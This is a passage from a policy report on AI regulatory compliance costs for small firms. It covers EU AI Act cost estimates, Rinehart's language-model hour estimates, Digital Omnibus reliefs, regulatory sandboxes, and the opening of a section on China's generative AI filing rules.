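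For the lowest forecast, €229,444, Pellegrino and colleagues assumed that publicly funded advice centres called European Digital Innovation Hubs would do all of the record-keeping and half of the work of providing information to users. They also assumed that the company's software bills would fall by 21%, although it isn't obvious why free advice would make a subscription cheaper. Much of this saving is a cost moved from the company to the taxpayer, because the work still has to be done.

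Pellegrino and colleagues prefer the two lower forecasts, and they are right that nobody should multiply a company's revenue by 17%. But the 4% is their assumption, and they don't set out the evidence behind it, so the lower totals, though more reasonable, are not much better supported.

### Hours of work under the US laws

The US frontier laws put their main duties on far larger companies, and the best-known compliance estimate for one of these laws is in hours. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Will Rinehart (June 2025) asked several language models to read New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, and estimate how much work it would create for one frontier developer. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At about 2,000 working hours a year, the first-year work would take roughly half to one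 and a half full-time employees.

The models' estimates are based on an earlier version of New York's bill, which was stricter than the law the state adopted and required, for instance, regular third-party audits. Even under that version, the cost is small for the companies that bear most of the duties. At $250 an hour, 2,810 hours would cost about $700,000, or 0.14% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold. Computing for safety tests would be an additional cost.

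Rinehart had tried the method three months earlier on rules for which officials had already published estimates. For *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), he told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours compliance would take. Two of the rules fall under California's consumer privacy law and do not concern frontier models.

Officials estimated that a privacy risk assessment would take 120 hours in the first year. Estimates from Claude and Grok ranged from 400 to 580 hours, and ChatGPT's from 90 to 250. For the rules on automated decisions, the official estimate was 240 to 360 hours, compared with 450 to 730 from Claude and Grok and 80 to 300 from ChatGPT. Rinehart concluded that governments systematically underestimate the cost of compliance. ChatGPT's first-year estimates don't support this conclusion, because they overlap with the official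 figures for both rules. The models' estimates were closer to each other for later years. Officials allowed 18 to 36 hours a year to update a risk assessment, while the models' estimates ranged from 40 to 240.

His third test used a proposed federal rule that would have required developers of advanced models to report to the Commerce Department. The department expected compliance to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, and said the rule would cover at most 15. Rinehart divided by 15 and got 333 hours per company, less than a third of Claude's estimate of 1,140. If he had assumed five companies, he would have got 1,000 hours each, close to Claude's estimate.

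A language model can quickly list the tasks in a long bill, including some that officials may have overlooked. Where its estimates vary widely, the bill may be unclear. But those estimates aren't based on companies' time sheets, and a high one doesn't show that the official figure is too low. The official figures are weak too. California's 120 hours came from conversations with people in the industry, and Rinehart cites a federal audit that found large errors in both directions in the government's paperwork estimates. Agreement between models wouldn't show that their estimates are right, because they are trained on much of the same text. A proper test would compare the models' estimates with the hours that companies record. California's frontier law has applied since January 2026, so researchers could now measure the time that developers spend complying with it.

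Cost estimates also depend on choices that have little to do with the law. *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, September 2025) used four AI models to estimate the cost of a broad California bill on automated decisions. Their ten-year estimates per company ranged from $620,000 to $8.3 million, a 13-fold difference. Part of the difference is real, because the lowest figure is for a company that uses an automated decision system and the highest is for one that develops it. But the models also used different wages, and Grok at first estimated the cost of two systems instead of one. Rinehart calls the estimates rough.

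Rinehart's wage figures are more useful for small firms. California's officials priced the 120 hours for a risk assessment at a blended wage of $56.40, or $6,768. He found that a cybersecurity consultant charges about $148 an hour, which brings the same 120 hours to $17,760. A company without compliance staff is more likely to pay the consultant's rate.

### A 50-person firm under two sets of assumptions

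The table shows what the main estimates include. Every euro figure is a forecast based on a draft of the AI Act, and the hours are a forecast based on a draft of the RAISE Act.

| Estimate | Covers | Quality system | Share of AI covered | Work firms would do anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renda and colleagues: €29,277 (17%) | One €170,000 system, per year | Left out | All | Counted |
| Renda and colleagues: €18,629 (11%) | One €170,000 system, per year | Left out | All | Deducted |
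| Renda and colleagues: €193,000 to €330,050, plus €71,400 a year | 100-person firm, one product | New | One high-risk product | None assumed |
| Renda and colleagues: €159,000 to €202,000 | 50-person firm, one product, first year | Existing | One high-risk product | Partly deducted |
| Mueller: €31 billion | EU economy, five years | Left out | All | Counted |
| Mueller: up to €400,000 | Small firm, one product, first year | New | One high-risk product | None assumed |
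| Pellegrino and colleagues: €3,977,779 | 150-person firm, per year | Left out | All, by revenue | Counted |
| Pellegrino and colleagues: €610,947 | 150-person firm, per year | Left out | All, by R&D spending | Counted |
| Pellegrino and colleagues: €301,200 | 150-person firm, per year | Running costs only | All, by R&D spending | Not separated |
| Pellegrino and colleagues: €229,444 | 150-person firm with public help, per year | Running costs only | All, by R&D spending | Not separated |
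| Rinehart: 1,070 to 2,810 hours | One frontier developer, first year | Not applicable | All frontier models | Not separated |

An example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a company with 50 employees sells one product, software for ranking job applicants, which cost €340,000 to develop. Renda and colleagues give a formula for the cost of the quality system and certification in the first year:

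cost = fixed part + variable part × (number of employees / 100)

They assumed that half of most set-up and audit costs are fixed and that the other half grows with the number of employees. For a company with no quality system, the fixed part is €167,100 to €235,625, and the variable part is €97,300 to €165,825 at 100 employees. The total is €216,000 to €319,000 with 50 employees and €177,000 to €252,000 with ten, because the fixed part makes up over 90% of a ten-person company's cost. The fixed part includes €62,400 for a full-time compliance employee, although a ten-person company would more likely give the job to someone who also does other work.

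If the 50-person company starts from nothing, it also pays the full 17% of its development costs, about €58,600. Its first-year total is then €274,000 to €377,000.

If the same company already has a quality system and tests its software well, the study's figure for the system and certification falls to between €159,000 and €202,000. This still includes €62,400 for the full-time employee, although Renda and colleagues write elsewhere that a company with an existing system would be paying for that work anyway. Without the salary, the range is €97,000 to €140,000. Meeting the five requirements costs about €37,300, which is 11% of the development cost instead of 17%. The first-year total is then €134,000 to €177,000, roughly half as much as before.

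Both totals are probably too high for this product. The study assumed that an outside body would check every high-risk system, as happens with many medical devices. Under Article 43 of the Act as adopted, a company that sells recruitment software assesses its own compliance. Removing the external audits and reviews saves €60,000 to €88,000. The company that starts from nothing would then pay €214,000 to €289,000 in the first year, and the well-prepared one €74,000 to €89,000. If each had revenue of €5 million, the unprepared company would spend 4% to 6% of it on compliance and the other less than 2%.

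The gap would be smaller for a second product, because by then both companies would have a quality system. By the study's figures, the paperwork for that product would cost either of them €7,500 to €22,500, plus the work of meeting the five requirements.

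## How much relief does the EU AI Act give small firms?

The EU AI Act does not exempt small firms from its high-risk duties, but it gives them simpler paperwork, lower fees, advice and lower maximum fines. The Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, extended some of this relief to somewhat larger companies and gave firms of every size more time to prepare.

Most of the Act's relief measures are for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). According to a guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute runs, SMEs have fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover below €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. EU law has no separate definition of a startup, so a startup qualifies if it stays within these limits.

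### Simpler documentation and quality systems

Before a company sells a high-risk system, Article 11 requires it to document how the system works, what data the system learned from, how the company tested it and what risks the company found. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) may provide this information on a simplified form, which the Commission has to create and outside certification bodies must accept. The form covers the same topics as the full documentation, so a small firm still has to run the tests, though it can write less about them.

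Article 17 lists 13 elements of a quality management system, and Article 63 lets some small firms meet some of them in a simplified way. The original Act limited this to microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, extended it to all SMEs without "partner" or "linked" enterprises. Broadly, that excludes firms in which another company owns at least a quarter. Venture capital funds generally don't count unless they control the firm, so a typical startup qualifies, but one that has sold 30% of its shares to a large software company does not.

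How much Article 63 saves a firm depends on Commission guidelines, which set out the elements a firm may simplify. Under the article, a firm that uses the simplified route must still meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring and incident reporting.

### Fees, advice and fines

The European Commission's *Article 62*, a page of its online guide to the Act, sets out the support that small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) must receive. Member states must offer them training, answer their questions about the rules, help them take part in writing technical standards, and give them priority in regulatory sandboxes, where firms test products under supervision. The Commission's AI Office must provide templates and an information website.

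Article 62 also lowers the fees for conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, in proportion to a firm's size and market, but it sets no percentage. The reduction only helps firms that need an outside body for this check. Among the Act's listed sensitive uses, only biometric systems such as facial recognition involve one. A company that sells recruitment or credit-scoring software checks its own compliance, so it has no fee to reduce. A small maker of medical devices could benefit if it can find an assessor. *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), by the app developers' trade association ACT, warns that too few bodies are authorised to do this work.

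For fines, Article 99 sets three pairs of maximum amounts, each consisting of a sum in euros and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover. For a large company the higher of the two is the ceiling, and for an SME it is the lower, under Article 99(6). If A is the fixed sum, p the percentage and T the turnover:

large company's ceiling = max(A, p × T)

SME's ceiling = min(A, p × T)

In each pair, the percentage of turnover is lower than the fixed amount when turnover is below €500 million, as it is for nearly every SME. The Omnibus added a similar rule for small mid-caps, the companies just above the SME limits, but that rule doesn't cover fines for banned practices.

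| Infringement | Maximum amounts | SME with €4 million turnover | Small mid-cap with €100 million turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% | €280,000 | €35 million |
| High-risk duties and most others | €15 million or 3% | €120,000 | €3 million |
| Misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €40,000 | €1 million |

Article 99(6) only limits how high a small firm's fine can go. The authority decides the amount case by case and must consider the firm's economic viability. The Act contains no automatic percentage discount, although some compliance vendors advertise this rule as one. Read literally, the rule gives a startup with no turnover in the previous year a ceiling of zero, although an authority could still order its product off the market.

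### Small providers of general-purpose models

The lower ceiling doesn't apply to a company fined as the provider of a general-purpose model. Article 101 sets those fines at up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, with no exception for SMEs. The maximum for a model developer with €4 million in turnover is therefore 125 times what it would be for a high-risk product.

Providers of general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Act requires reporting commitments under the Code to reflect differences in providers' size and capacity. An early draft had separate performance indicators for SMEs, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, but the final Code is vaguer. Its safety and security chapter allows for simplified compliance by SMEs and small mid-caps, such as exemption from some reporting commitments.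 This relief has little practical value for SMEs because the chapter covers models with systemic risk, which few of them can afford to train. The copyright chapter calls for measures in proportion to a provider's size. The Omnibus did not change the duties of general-purpose providers, which ACT lists among its disappointments.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Small mid-caps have fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million. They can now use the simplified documentation form, and the Act expressly lets them scale their quality system to their size. They don't get the simplified elements under Article 63 or the reduced assessment fees. Extending some relief to small mid-caps makes growth less costly for a company about to hire its 250th employee. It also covers firms with around 500 employees, the size at which Trebbi and colleagues found the heaviest compliance burden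 in the United States.

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months, to December 2027, for listed uses and by a year, to August 2028, for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have linked the start of these duties to the availability of standards and guidance, with a final deadline in case they were late. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, so small firms can plan ahead but may have to comply before the standards are ready.

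The Commission also wanted to end two duties, but lawmakers only softened them. The first, which the Act calls AI literacy, required every company that supplies or uses AI at work to ensure, from February 2025, that its staff understood it well enough. The Commission proposed giving this task to governments. Lawmakers kept the duty on companies, which must now "take measures to support" their staff's AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

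The other duty is registration. A provider whose system has a listed use but does only a minor task, such as preparing files for a human decision, can conclude that the system isn't high-risk, but must still register it in a public EU database. The Commission proposed to drop this requirement, but lawmakers kept it and shortened the entry. Providers no longer have to summarise their reasons for deciding the system isn't high-risk or list the countries where they sell it.

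Some product makers gain more, because their AI no longer counts as high-risk. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only adds convenience or improves performance, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For example, software that shortens the wait for a lift could fall outside the high-risk rules, but software that keeps the doors from closing on a passenger would not.

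### The Commission's savings estimate

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) put the savings from the proposed AI amendments at €297.2 million to €433.2 million. It multiplied the number of companies or officials affected by the hours each would save and by an hourly wage. For the plan to drop registration, the calculation ran as follows:

- 222,750 companies use AI, and a third of them, 74,250, also develop it.
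- A tenth of those, 7,425, provide high-risk systems.
- A fifth of those, 1,485, could claim that their system does only a minor task.
- Each would save 2.5 hours at €40 an hour, or €100.

The total is €148,500 a year for the whole EU. Full abolition would have saved each company only €100 a year, and the shorter entry that lawmakers adopted saves less.

Another €3.7 million of the estimated savings would go to governments. The Commission assumed that supervising certain AI systems centrally would take 55 staff, compared with 117 in the member states, and valued each of the 62 posts saved at €60,000 a year. Simplified documentation would save €225 million a year, according to eeNews Europe's *EU digital package promises €155b in savings*. SMEs already had the right to simplified documentation under the original Act, so if the €225 million includes only the amendment's effect, most of it should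 go to small mid-caps.

The estimate is for the proposal rather than the law as adopted, and nobody has measured the actual savings. The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) disputes that they were technical and calls the savings estimates simplistic and one-sided, because other effects could outweigh the savings. The registration figure supports the criticism that the estimates are simplistic, because it multiplies three assumed shares together.

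### A 40-person firm with one recruitment tool

Suppose a company with 40 employees and €4 million in turnover plans to launch software that ranks job applicants in early 2028. It can't avoid high-risk status by claiming that the software does only a minor task, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people. The table shows the company's main duties and the relief it gets for being small.

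| Duty | What the company has to do | Relief for its size |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Find out how the ranking could harm applicants and reduce the risk | None |
| Data (Article 10) | Check training and test data for errors, gaps and bias | None |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Describe the system, its tests and their results | Simplified form |
| Record-keeping (Article 12) | Build software that logs its own operation | None |
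| Instructions (Article 13) | Tell employers how to use the software and where it fails | None |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Let a recruiter understand and overrule the ranking | None |
| Accuracy and security (Article 15) | Measure errors and protect the system from attack | None |
| Quality management (Articles 17 and 63) | Write and follow internal procedures | Some elements simplified, the rest scaled to size |
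| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Check its own compliance | None, as it pays no outside assessor |
| Registration (Article 49) | Enter the product in the EU database | None |
| Monitoring and incidents (Articles 72 and 73) | Track performance after sale and report serious incidents | None, though the Commission must publish a template for firms of any size |

Critics usually complain that the reliefs cut fees and paperwork but leave the engineering work, and the table largely supports them. To test whether the software ranks women below equally qualified men and correct any gap, for example, engineers still have to assemble test applications, compare the rankings, find the cause, change the system and test it again. The simplified form shortens only the report at the end. ACT similarly argues that the delay does not reduce the cost of a high-risk product, which it says can reach hundreds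 of thousands of euros.

Paperwork may still account for most of the cost. For a 50-person firm that starts from nothing and assesses its own product, the forecast based on the study by Renda and colleagues is a first-year cost of €214,000 to €289,000, with the quality system making up 73% to 80%. If the Commission's guidelines let a firm halve its quality-system cost, it would save about €78,000 to €115,000, more than the €58,600 forecast for all the technical requirements. If the guidelines only shorten a few documents, the saving could be negligible. The complaint is valid for the engineering, but it's too early to say the reliefs are worth little.

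Article 25 could also reduce the engineering work. If the company builds its software on another developer's model, the two must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the company needs to comply. Since the Omnibus, breaching this duty can lead to a fine. Test results from the supplier could spare a small firm some work, although a 40-person customer has little power to negotiate with a company the size of OpenAI.

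### Did the delay reward firms that had not prepared?

A company that prepared for the August 2026 deadline spent money that a less careful competitor could keep for another 16 months. If it hired one full-time compliance employee at €62,400 a year, as Renda and colleagues forecast, it will have paid about €83,200 in salary over that period. The European Commission reported that nearly all the NGOs that responded to its autumn 2025 consultation opposed a delay, as did some standards bodies. They warned that a delay would send the wrong signal to companies about to invest in compliance.

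But the company would have been preparing for rules that were still unclear. The technical standards were late, and *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that new draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk coincided with the final text of the Omnibus. That text appeared nine days before the original deadline. A small firm with one product could have spent its budget on procedures it later had to redo. Much of the early work, such as testing for bias, will still be useful in December 2027.

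The exemption for products already on the market is harder to defend. If a company lawfully sells its ranking software to one employer before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same design to private employers afterwards without meeting the high-risk duties. A startup that launches a rival product a week after that date has to meet all of them. The exemption ends when the design changes significantly, so its value depends on how often a company updates its software and what counts as a significant change. It favours established firms over new ones, whatever their size, and gives them a reason to postpone improvements.

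Small firms' representatives have asked for different things. In EUbusiness' *SMEunited commends pragmatic approach in the Digital Package to ensure SME readiness* (2025), SMEunited president Petri Salminen welcomed a delay until standards and guidance were ready, because SMEs need clear rules before they start work. He was praising the Commission's proposal, and the fixed dates in the final law don't guarantee that standards and guidance will be ready in time. In the Commission's consultation, large companies especially asked for a later start. Many SMEs wanted practical tools, guidance and subsidised assessments, and did not necessarily want the law to change. Many SME associations also asked the Commission to keep the essential rules that give small firms a level playing field with larger competitors.

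ACT takes a position between these. It lobbied for the extension to small mid-caps and welcomed the extra time, but it still wants templates and other practical help. A later deadline is most useful to a small firm if that help arrives well beforehand. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish its template for monitoring plans, only three months before the recruitment company has to comply.

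### Protection for the people affected

Faulty hiring software does the same harm to an applicant it rejects even if its maker has only 40 employees. Staff numbers are also a poor guide to how many people a product affects, since a small company can sell the same tool to hundreds of employers. Lawmakers tried to address this by simplifying how small firms show that they comply while keeping the requirements themselves. Under the Omnibus, simplified quality systems must not affect the level of protection.

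This should limit the harm, provided that authorities can still spot a bad product from shorter documents. The harm from the delay is more certain, because applicants have to wait 16 months longer for the Act's protections, although data protection and discrimination law already apply. The European Commission accepted that postponing the rules could delay their benefits for fundamental rights, but considered this proportionate because applying them without standards might have been unworkable or extremely expensive.

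The lower ceiling on fines may weaken protection more than the simpler forms do. The recruitment company's maximum fine for breaking a high-risk duty is €120,000, well below the forecast first-year compliance cost for a slightly larger firm. A company that cared only about money would choose the fine if it expected no other consequence. But it could be fined for each infringement, and an order to withdraw its only product would end its income. Employers may also refuse to buy software without proof of compliance.

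## Do regulatory sandboxes lower costs for small developers?

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new product under a regulator's supervision and gets advice on the law. For a small developer, this can replace some paid legal advice and reduce the risk of building something it can't legally sell. No AI sandbox appears to have published figures on how much its participants saved, so it is unknown whether sandboxes make compliance cheaper overall. The best evidence comes from British finance and concerns money raised from investors.

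### From application to exit report

The AI Act requires every EU country to set up a sandbox, alone or jointly with others. The Commission published the detailed rules in November 2026. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a page on a Norwegian site about EU law, reproduces the reasoning behind them. The 40-person company with the applicant-ranking software would go through five stages.

A developer that wants to join a sandbox first applies to the national authority. According to newmoney's *ΕΕ*, a Greek news report on the new rules, the applicant must show that its product is not yet on the market or has changed substantially since its release. The authority must answer within three months, under the Act's text in *Article 58* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. SMEs take part for free unless their project causes exceptional costs, which the authority must announce beforehand. Larger companies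 may have to pay the full cost of the service, so a growing company can lose free access when it passes the SME limits.

The authority then selects participants based on how new the product is, how much regulators would learn about the sector from the project, how the public would benefit and how many projects its staff can handle. SMEs have priority, but only if they meet these criteria. A sandbox therefore suits a company with an unusual legal question better than one that understands its duties but can't afford to comply. A ranking tool similar to ten existing products, for example, might not be admitted.

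Next, the company and the authority agree on a written plan that sets out the tests, timetable, safeguards and help from officials. The company might start by running its software on old applications to see whether it ranks women below equally qualified men. It could then try the software on live vacancies while recruiters still read every application.

During the tests, officials review the results and advise on the law. They can suspend or end a test that seriously endangers people's health, safety or rights.

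At the end of the sandbox, the authority gives the company written proof of what the company did there and an exit report on the results. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) argue in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* that these documents speed up the later conformity assessment. That is plausible for a medical device that an outside body has to examine. The recruitment company has no outside assessor, but an exit report might reassure an employer who is thinking of buying.

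### What legal protection does a participant get?

National authorities may not fine a sandbox participant for breaking the AI Act if the participant keeps to the sandbox plan and follows their guidance in good faith (*Article 57*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The participant stays liable for any damage to other people, so a job applicant harmed in a live test could sue.

According to Europalov's text, a participant that leaves the sandbox gets no legal presumption that its product complies. Authorities and assessors should view the exit report favourably and speed up their checks "to a reasonable extent", but they can still find a fault that the sandbox officials missed.

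The protection from fines has limited value, because most high-risk duties begin when a product goes on the market and a sandbox mainly covers the time before that. Even without a sandbox, the maximum fine for a company with €4 million in turnover is only €120,000. Protection under other laws could matter more. If the data protection authority supervises the project and gives guidance, Article 57 also rules out fines under the GDPR, which can be far higher.

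Article 59 allows participants to reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, such as hospital records, to develop AI in the public interest. A company couldn't get this permission by hiring a lawyer. The developer must show that anonymous or synthetic data wouldn't be good enough, keep the personal data in a separate, protected environment and delete them afterwards. The permission covers only certain fields, including health, energy, transport and public administration, so it would help a startup whose software detects tumours but not one whose software ranks job applicants for private employers.

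### A deadline four months before the duties begin

The original Act required every member state to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026. In May 2026, when lawmakers agreed to postpone this by a year, only one of the 27 had one, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). That country was Spain, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. The briefing cites an August 2025 count in which five other countries were setting one up, four had said they would and 16 had not announced any plans. Including Spain, these figures add up to 26, so the count does not account for one member state.

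artificialintelligenceact.eu also lists Luxembourg and Lithuania. The disagreement probably comes from what counts as a sandbox, since Luxembourg's data protection authority runs a programme that deals with privacy law rather than the AI Act as a whole. Other countries have started with trials. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, describes a pilot that simulates a sandbox and its part in EUSAiR, a European pilot project.

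Countries now have until 2 August 2027 to open their sandboxes, and the duties for listed high-risk uses start on 2 December 2027. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and takes the full three months to answer an application made that day, the recruitment company has one month left for the plan and all the tests. Developers of AI in regulated products have until August 2028, which leaves them a more useful nine months.

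The sandbox could even cost the company money. If waiting for a place delays the product's launch until 2028, the company misses the exemption for products already on the market.

Article 60 also allows a company to test a high-risk product in real conditions without a sandbox. The company still needs a plan and has to protect the people involved, but it doesn't compete for a sandbox place. The European Union's Omnibus extended this option to AI in products such as medical devices and machinery.

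The Omnibus also allows the Commission's AI Office to open a sandbox for the whole EU. The Commission originally planned to start one in 2028, but the final law makes it optional and sets no date. The sandbox would cover AI systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. SMEs and small mid-caps would have priority, but few of them are likely to qualify. A startup that builds on another company's model would normally have to apply to a national sandbox.

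### The British finance sandbox

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016. Participants could try a financial service on a limited number of customers, usually for up to six months. The FCA accepted 50 of 146 applications in the first two rounds, and 41 of the accepted applicants went on to test a product.

Supporters of AI sandboxes often cite two figures from the FCA's sandbox. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, firms that completed their tests received 6.6 times as much investment as others, and the FCA authorised participants 40% faster than usual. The investment figure is a poor measure of the sandbox's effect because the FCA chose firms with new ideas and products that were ready to test, which investors also look for. Many of those firms would have raised more than others even without the sandbox.

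Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the sandbox from the effect of selection in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024). Because the FCA admitted firms in successive groups, they could compare how funding changed after a firm entered with how it changed over the same period at firms that hadn't entered:

effect = (participants' funding after − before) − (other firms' funding after − before)

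Cornelli and colleagues found that entering the sandbox increased the capital a firm raised by 15% and made it 50% more likely to raise any. To illustrate the first estimate with invented amounts, suppose participants raised £1 million each before they entered and £1.5 million afterwards, while the other firms went from £1 million to £1.3 million. The other firms' increase suggests that participants would have raised £1.3 million without the sandbox, so its estimated effect is £200,000, or about 15%.

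The method controls for lasting differences between firms, such as a more talented founder, but can't fully control for timing. A firm may apply to a sandbox just when it is ready to grow and seek investors, in which case some of the new money would have come anyway. Still, 15% is a far more believable estimate than 6.6 times.

Cornelli and colleagues found signs that the sandbox gave investors better information and lowered regulatory costs. The benefits were larger for small and young firms, which investors know least about. But the study measured how much capital firms raised, not what they spent on compliance. If investors treat a place in the sandbox as a mark of quality, a participant can raise more money without spending any less on compliance. Some of that money might otherwise have gone to a competitor that didn't get a place.

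The 40% faster authorisation is closer to a cost saving, since a startup pays salaries while it waits for permission to trade. This saving would mostly not apply under the AI Act, though. A British payments company needs a licence before it can open, but most companies with a high-risk AI product don't, so they have no wait for a sandbox to shorten.

### What AI sandboxes have produced

The AI programmes are smaller and newer, and none seems to have put a figure on compliance costs saved.

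| Programme | Participants | Length | What they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, AI Act pilot | 12 high-risk systems | Opened in 2025 | Advice on meeting the Act's requirements |
| UK, data protection | 10 of 64 applicants in the first round | About a year | Advice, and some assurance against enforcement for accidental breaches |
| Norway, data protection | 4 of 25 applicants in the first round | About six months | Advice and a public report, with no exemption from the law |
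| UK, AI Airlock for medical devices | 5 products chosen for the pilot, 7 for the second phase | Several months | Tests and discussions with the regulator, but no approval |
| Utah | Individual agreements, the first in 2024 | 12 months, renewable once | Lighter penalties or changes to particular rules |
| Texas | Programme began in 2026 | Up to 36 months | Freedom from punishment under the rules that the state waives |

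Spain's pilot is the most relevant to the AI Act. According to Marcelin, the Spanish authority learned enough from the 12 systems to publish compliance guidelines in December 2025. But the participants started before the technical standards were ready, so they may have to rewrite parts of their documentation.

The two data protection sandboxes have run longest. Britain's first group included Heathrow Airport and the health service's digital arm, as well as smaller companies such as Onfido, which checks people's identity from photographs and used the sandbox to study bias in face recognition. In Norway, a small company called Secure Practice wanted to profile employees so that it could tailor their training in recognising fraudulent emails. The regulator helped it work out who was responsible for the data and how to stop employers from seeing individual profiles. Such changes cost much less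 at the design stage than once customers are using the product. This may be the main way a sandbox saves a small firm money, but the saving is hard to measure because nobody knows what the company would have built without the advice.

The AI Airlock covers medical products, including software based on language models, whose behaviour is hard to test with existing methods. The pilot participants ranged from Philips to small health technology companies. They worked with the regulator on problems such as detecting invented statements in a summary of a patient's scan. Each company still had to go through the normal approval process.

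Utah's programme is different because the state can change the rule itself. Its first agreement gave ElizaChat, a company developing a mental health chatbot for teenagers, time to correct any violation before facing a penalty. In January 2026, Utah announced an agreement that lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew certain prescriptions. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and after that the software can renew prescriptions without a doctor reviewing each one. This saves Doctronic the cost of paying a doctor for every renewal, but it also removes a protection for patients, which better legal advice would not do.

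The Texas programme is too new to judge. Participants must report to the state every quarter on how their systems perform and what risks have appeared, which adds some paperwork. According to Sentinella and Casovan's *Global AI sandboxes*, more states may follow because the Trump administration's AI Action Plan supports sandboxes across the country.

### Few places, but guidance for everyone

The most serious objection to sandboxes is that they are too small to offset a fixed cost that falls on every company outside them. The Commission estimated that 7,425 companies in the EU provide high-risk systems. If each of the 27 countries ran a sandbox as large as Spain's, together they would have room for 324 systems at a time, which would cover about 4% of those companies if each entered one system.

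Taking part also uses staff time. If the recruitment company assigned one employee to the project half-time for six months, at the €62,400 annual salary that Renda and colleagues used, it would spend €15,600. The sandbox lowers the company's costs only if it saves the company more than that in legal fees and later corrections. Marcelin cites a study of finance sandboxes in which the World Bank warned that extra administration and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits.

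Regulators also need staff who understand both machine learning and product safety law. Such people are scarce, and a small country has to recruit them while it is setting up ordinary enforcement. *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) lists regulators' capacity as one of three main challenges, along with coordination between countries and making sandboxes attractive to companies.

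Poor coordination could lead companies to choose the least demanding sandbox. The Commission's rules are meant to prevent this with common selection criteria and templates. Participation must also have the same legal effect in every member state, which helps a small company that wants to sell across Europe. But this also makes a lenient sandbox more attractive, because an exit report from a careless authority formally counts as much as one from a careful authority.

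Supporters can reply that a sandbox also helps companies that never enter it, because once officials have worked out how a rule applies to one product, they can publish the answer. If a good guide saved each of the 7,425 companies ten hours at €40 an hour, the total saving would be almost €3 million. To match that, Spain's 12 participants would each have to save about €250,000, close to the entire first-year compliance cost forecast for a 50-person company starting from nothing.

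The better case for sandboxes is that they can help companies outside them, provided that authorities publish what they learn in a form those companies can use. The EU rules encourage authorities to publish exit reports in a widely understood language, but the participant must agree, and it may not want competitors to read about its difficulties. General guidelines like Spain's avoid that problem. Regulators could also write such guidelines without a sandbox, by answering companies' questions, but they would learn less about how the products work in practice.

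What officials learn from sandboxes might eventually lead to simpler rules. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a non-binding recommendation on national sandboxes in general, and *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes it as an attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

### Sandboxes and frontier safety

All the AI sandboxes described here cover products, privacy or professional rules. None appears to have tested how a developer should meet frontier safety duties, such as checking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. The AI Act defines a sandbox as a place to develop and test an "AI system", while its systemic-risk duties apply to general-purpose models. The EU-level sandbox would also be limited to AI systems. A company might use it to test a chatbot built on its own model, but the law doesn't clearly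 offer help with the model's safety framework or protection from the separate fines for model providers.

The voluntary arrangements under which governments test some frontier models before release don't come with free places for small firms or protection from fines.

Few small firms have frontier duties today, so they lose little from this gap. A frontier sandbox would be most useful to a startup that is approaching a compute threshold for the first time and has to write a safety framework without a large company's staff or experience. Designing one for an open-weight developer would be harder, because officials could supervise the tests before release but couldn't end a real-world trial once people had downloaded the weights.

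## How does China's filing system for generative AI affect smaller firms?

A company in China usually has to file a chatbot with the government before offering it to the public. The rules don't exempt small firms, so a ten-person startup faces the same requirement as Alibaba. A company that builds on a model someone else has already filed can use a shorter procedure, called registration.

### Who has to file

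The main legal text is China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). It covers anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API. Article 17 requires providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

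Algorithm filing is older than the Measures. According to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), rules from March 2022 introduced it for algorithms that do things such as recommend videos or rank search results. Rules from January 2023 extended it to software that generates text, voices, images or virtual people. The 2023 rules apply to the company that runs a service and to the company that supplies its technology.

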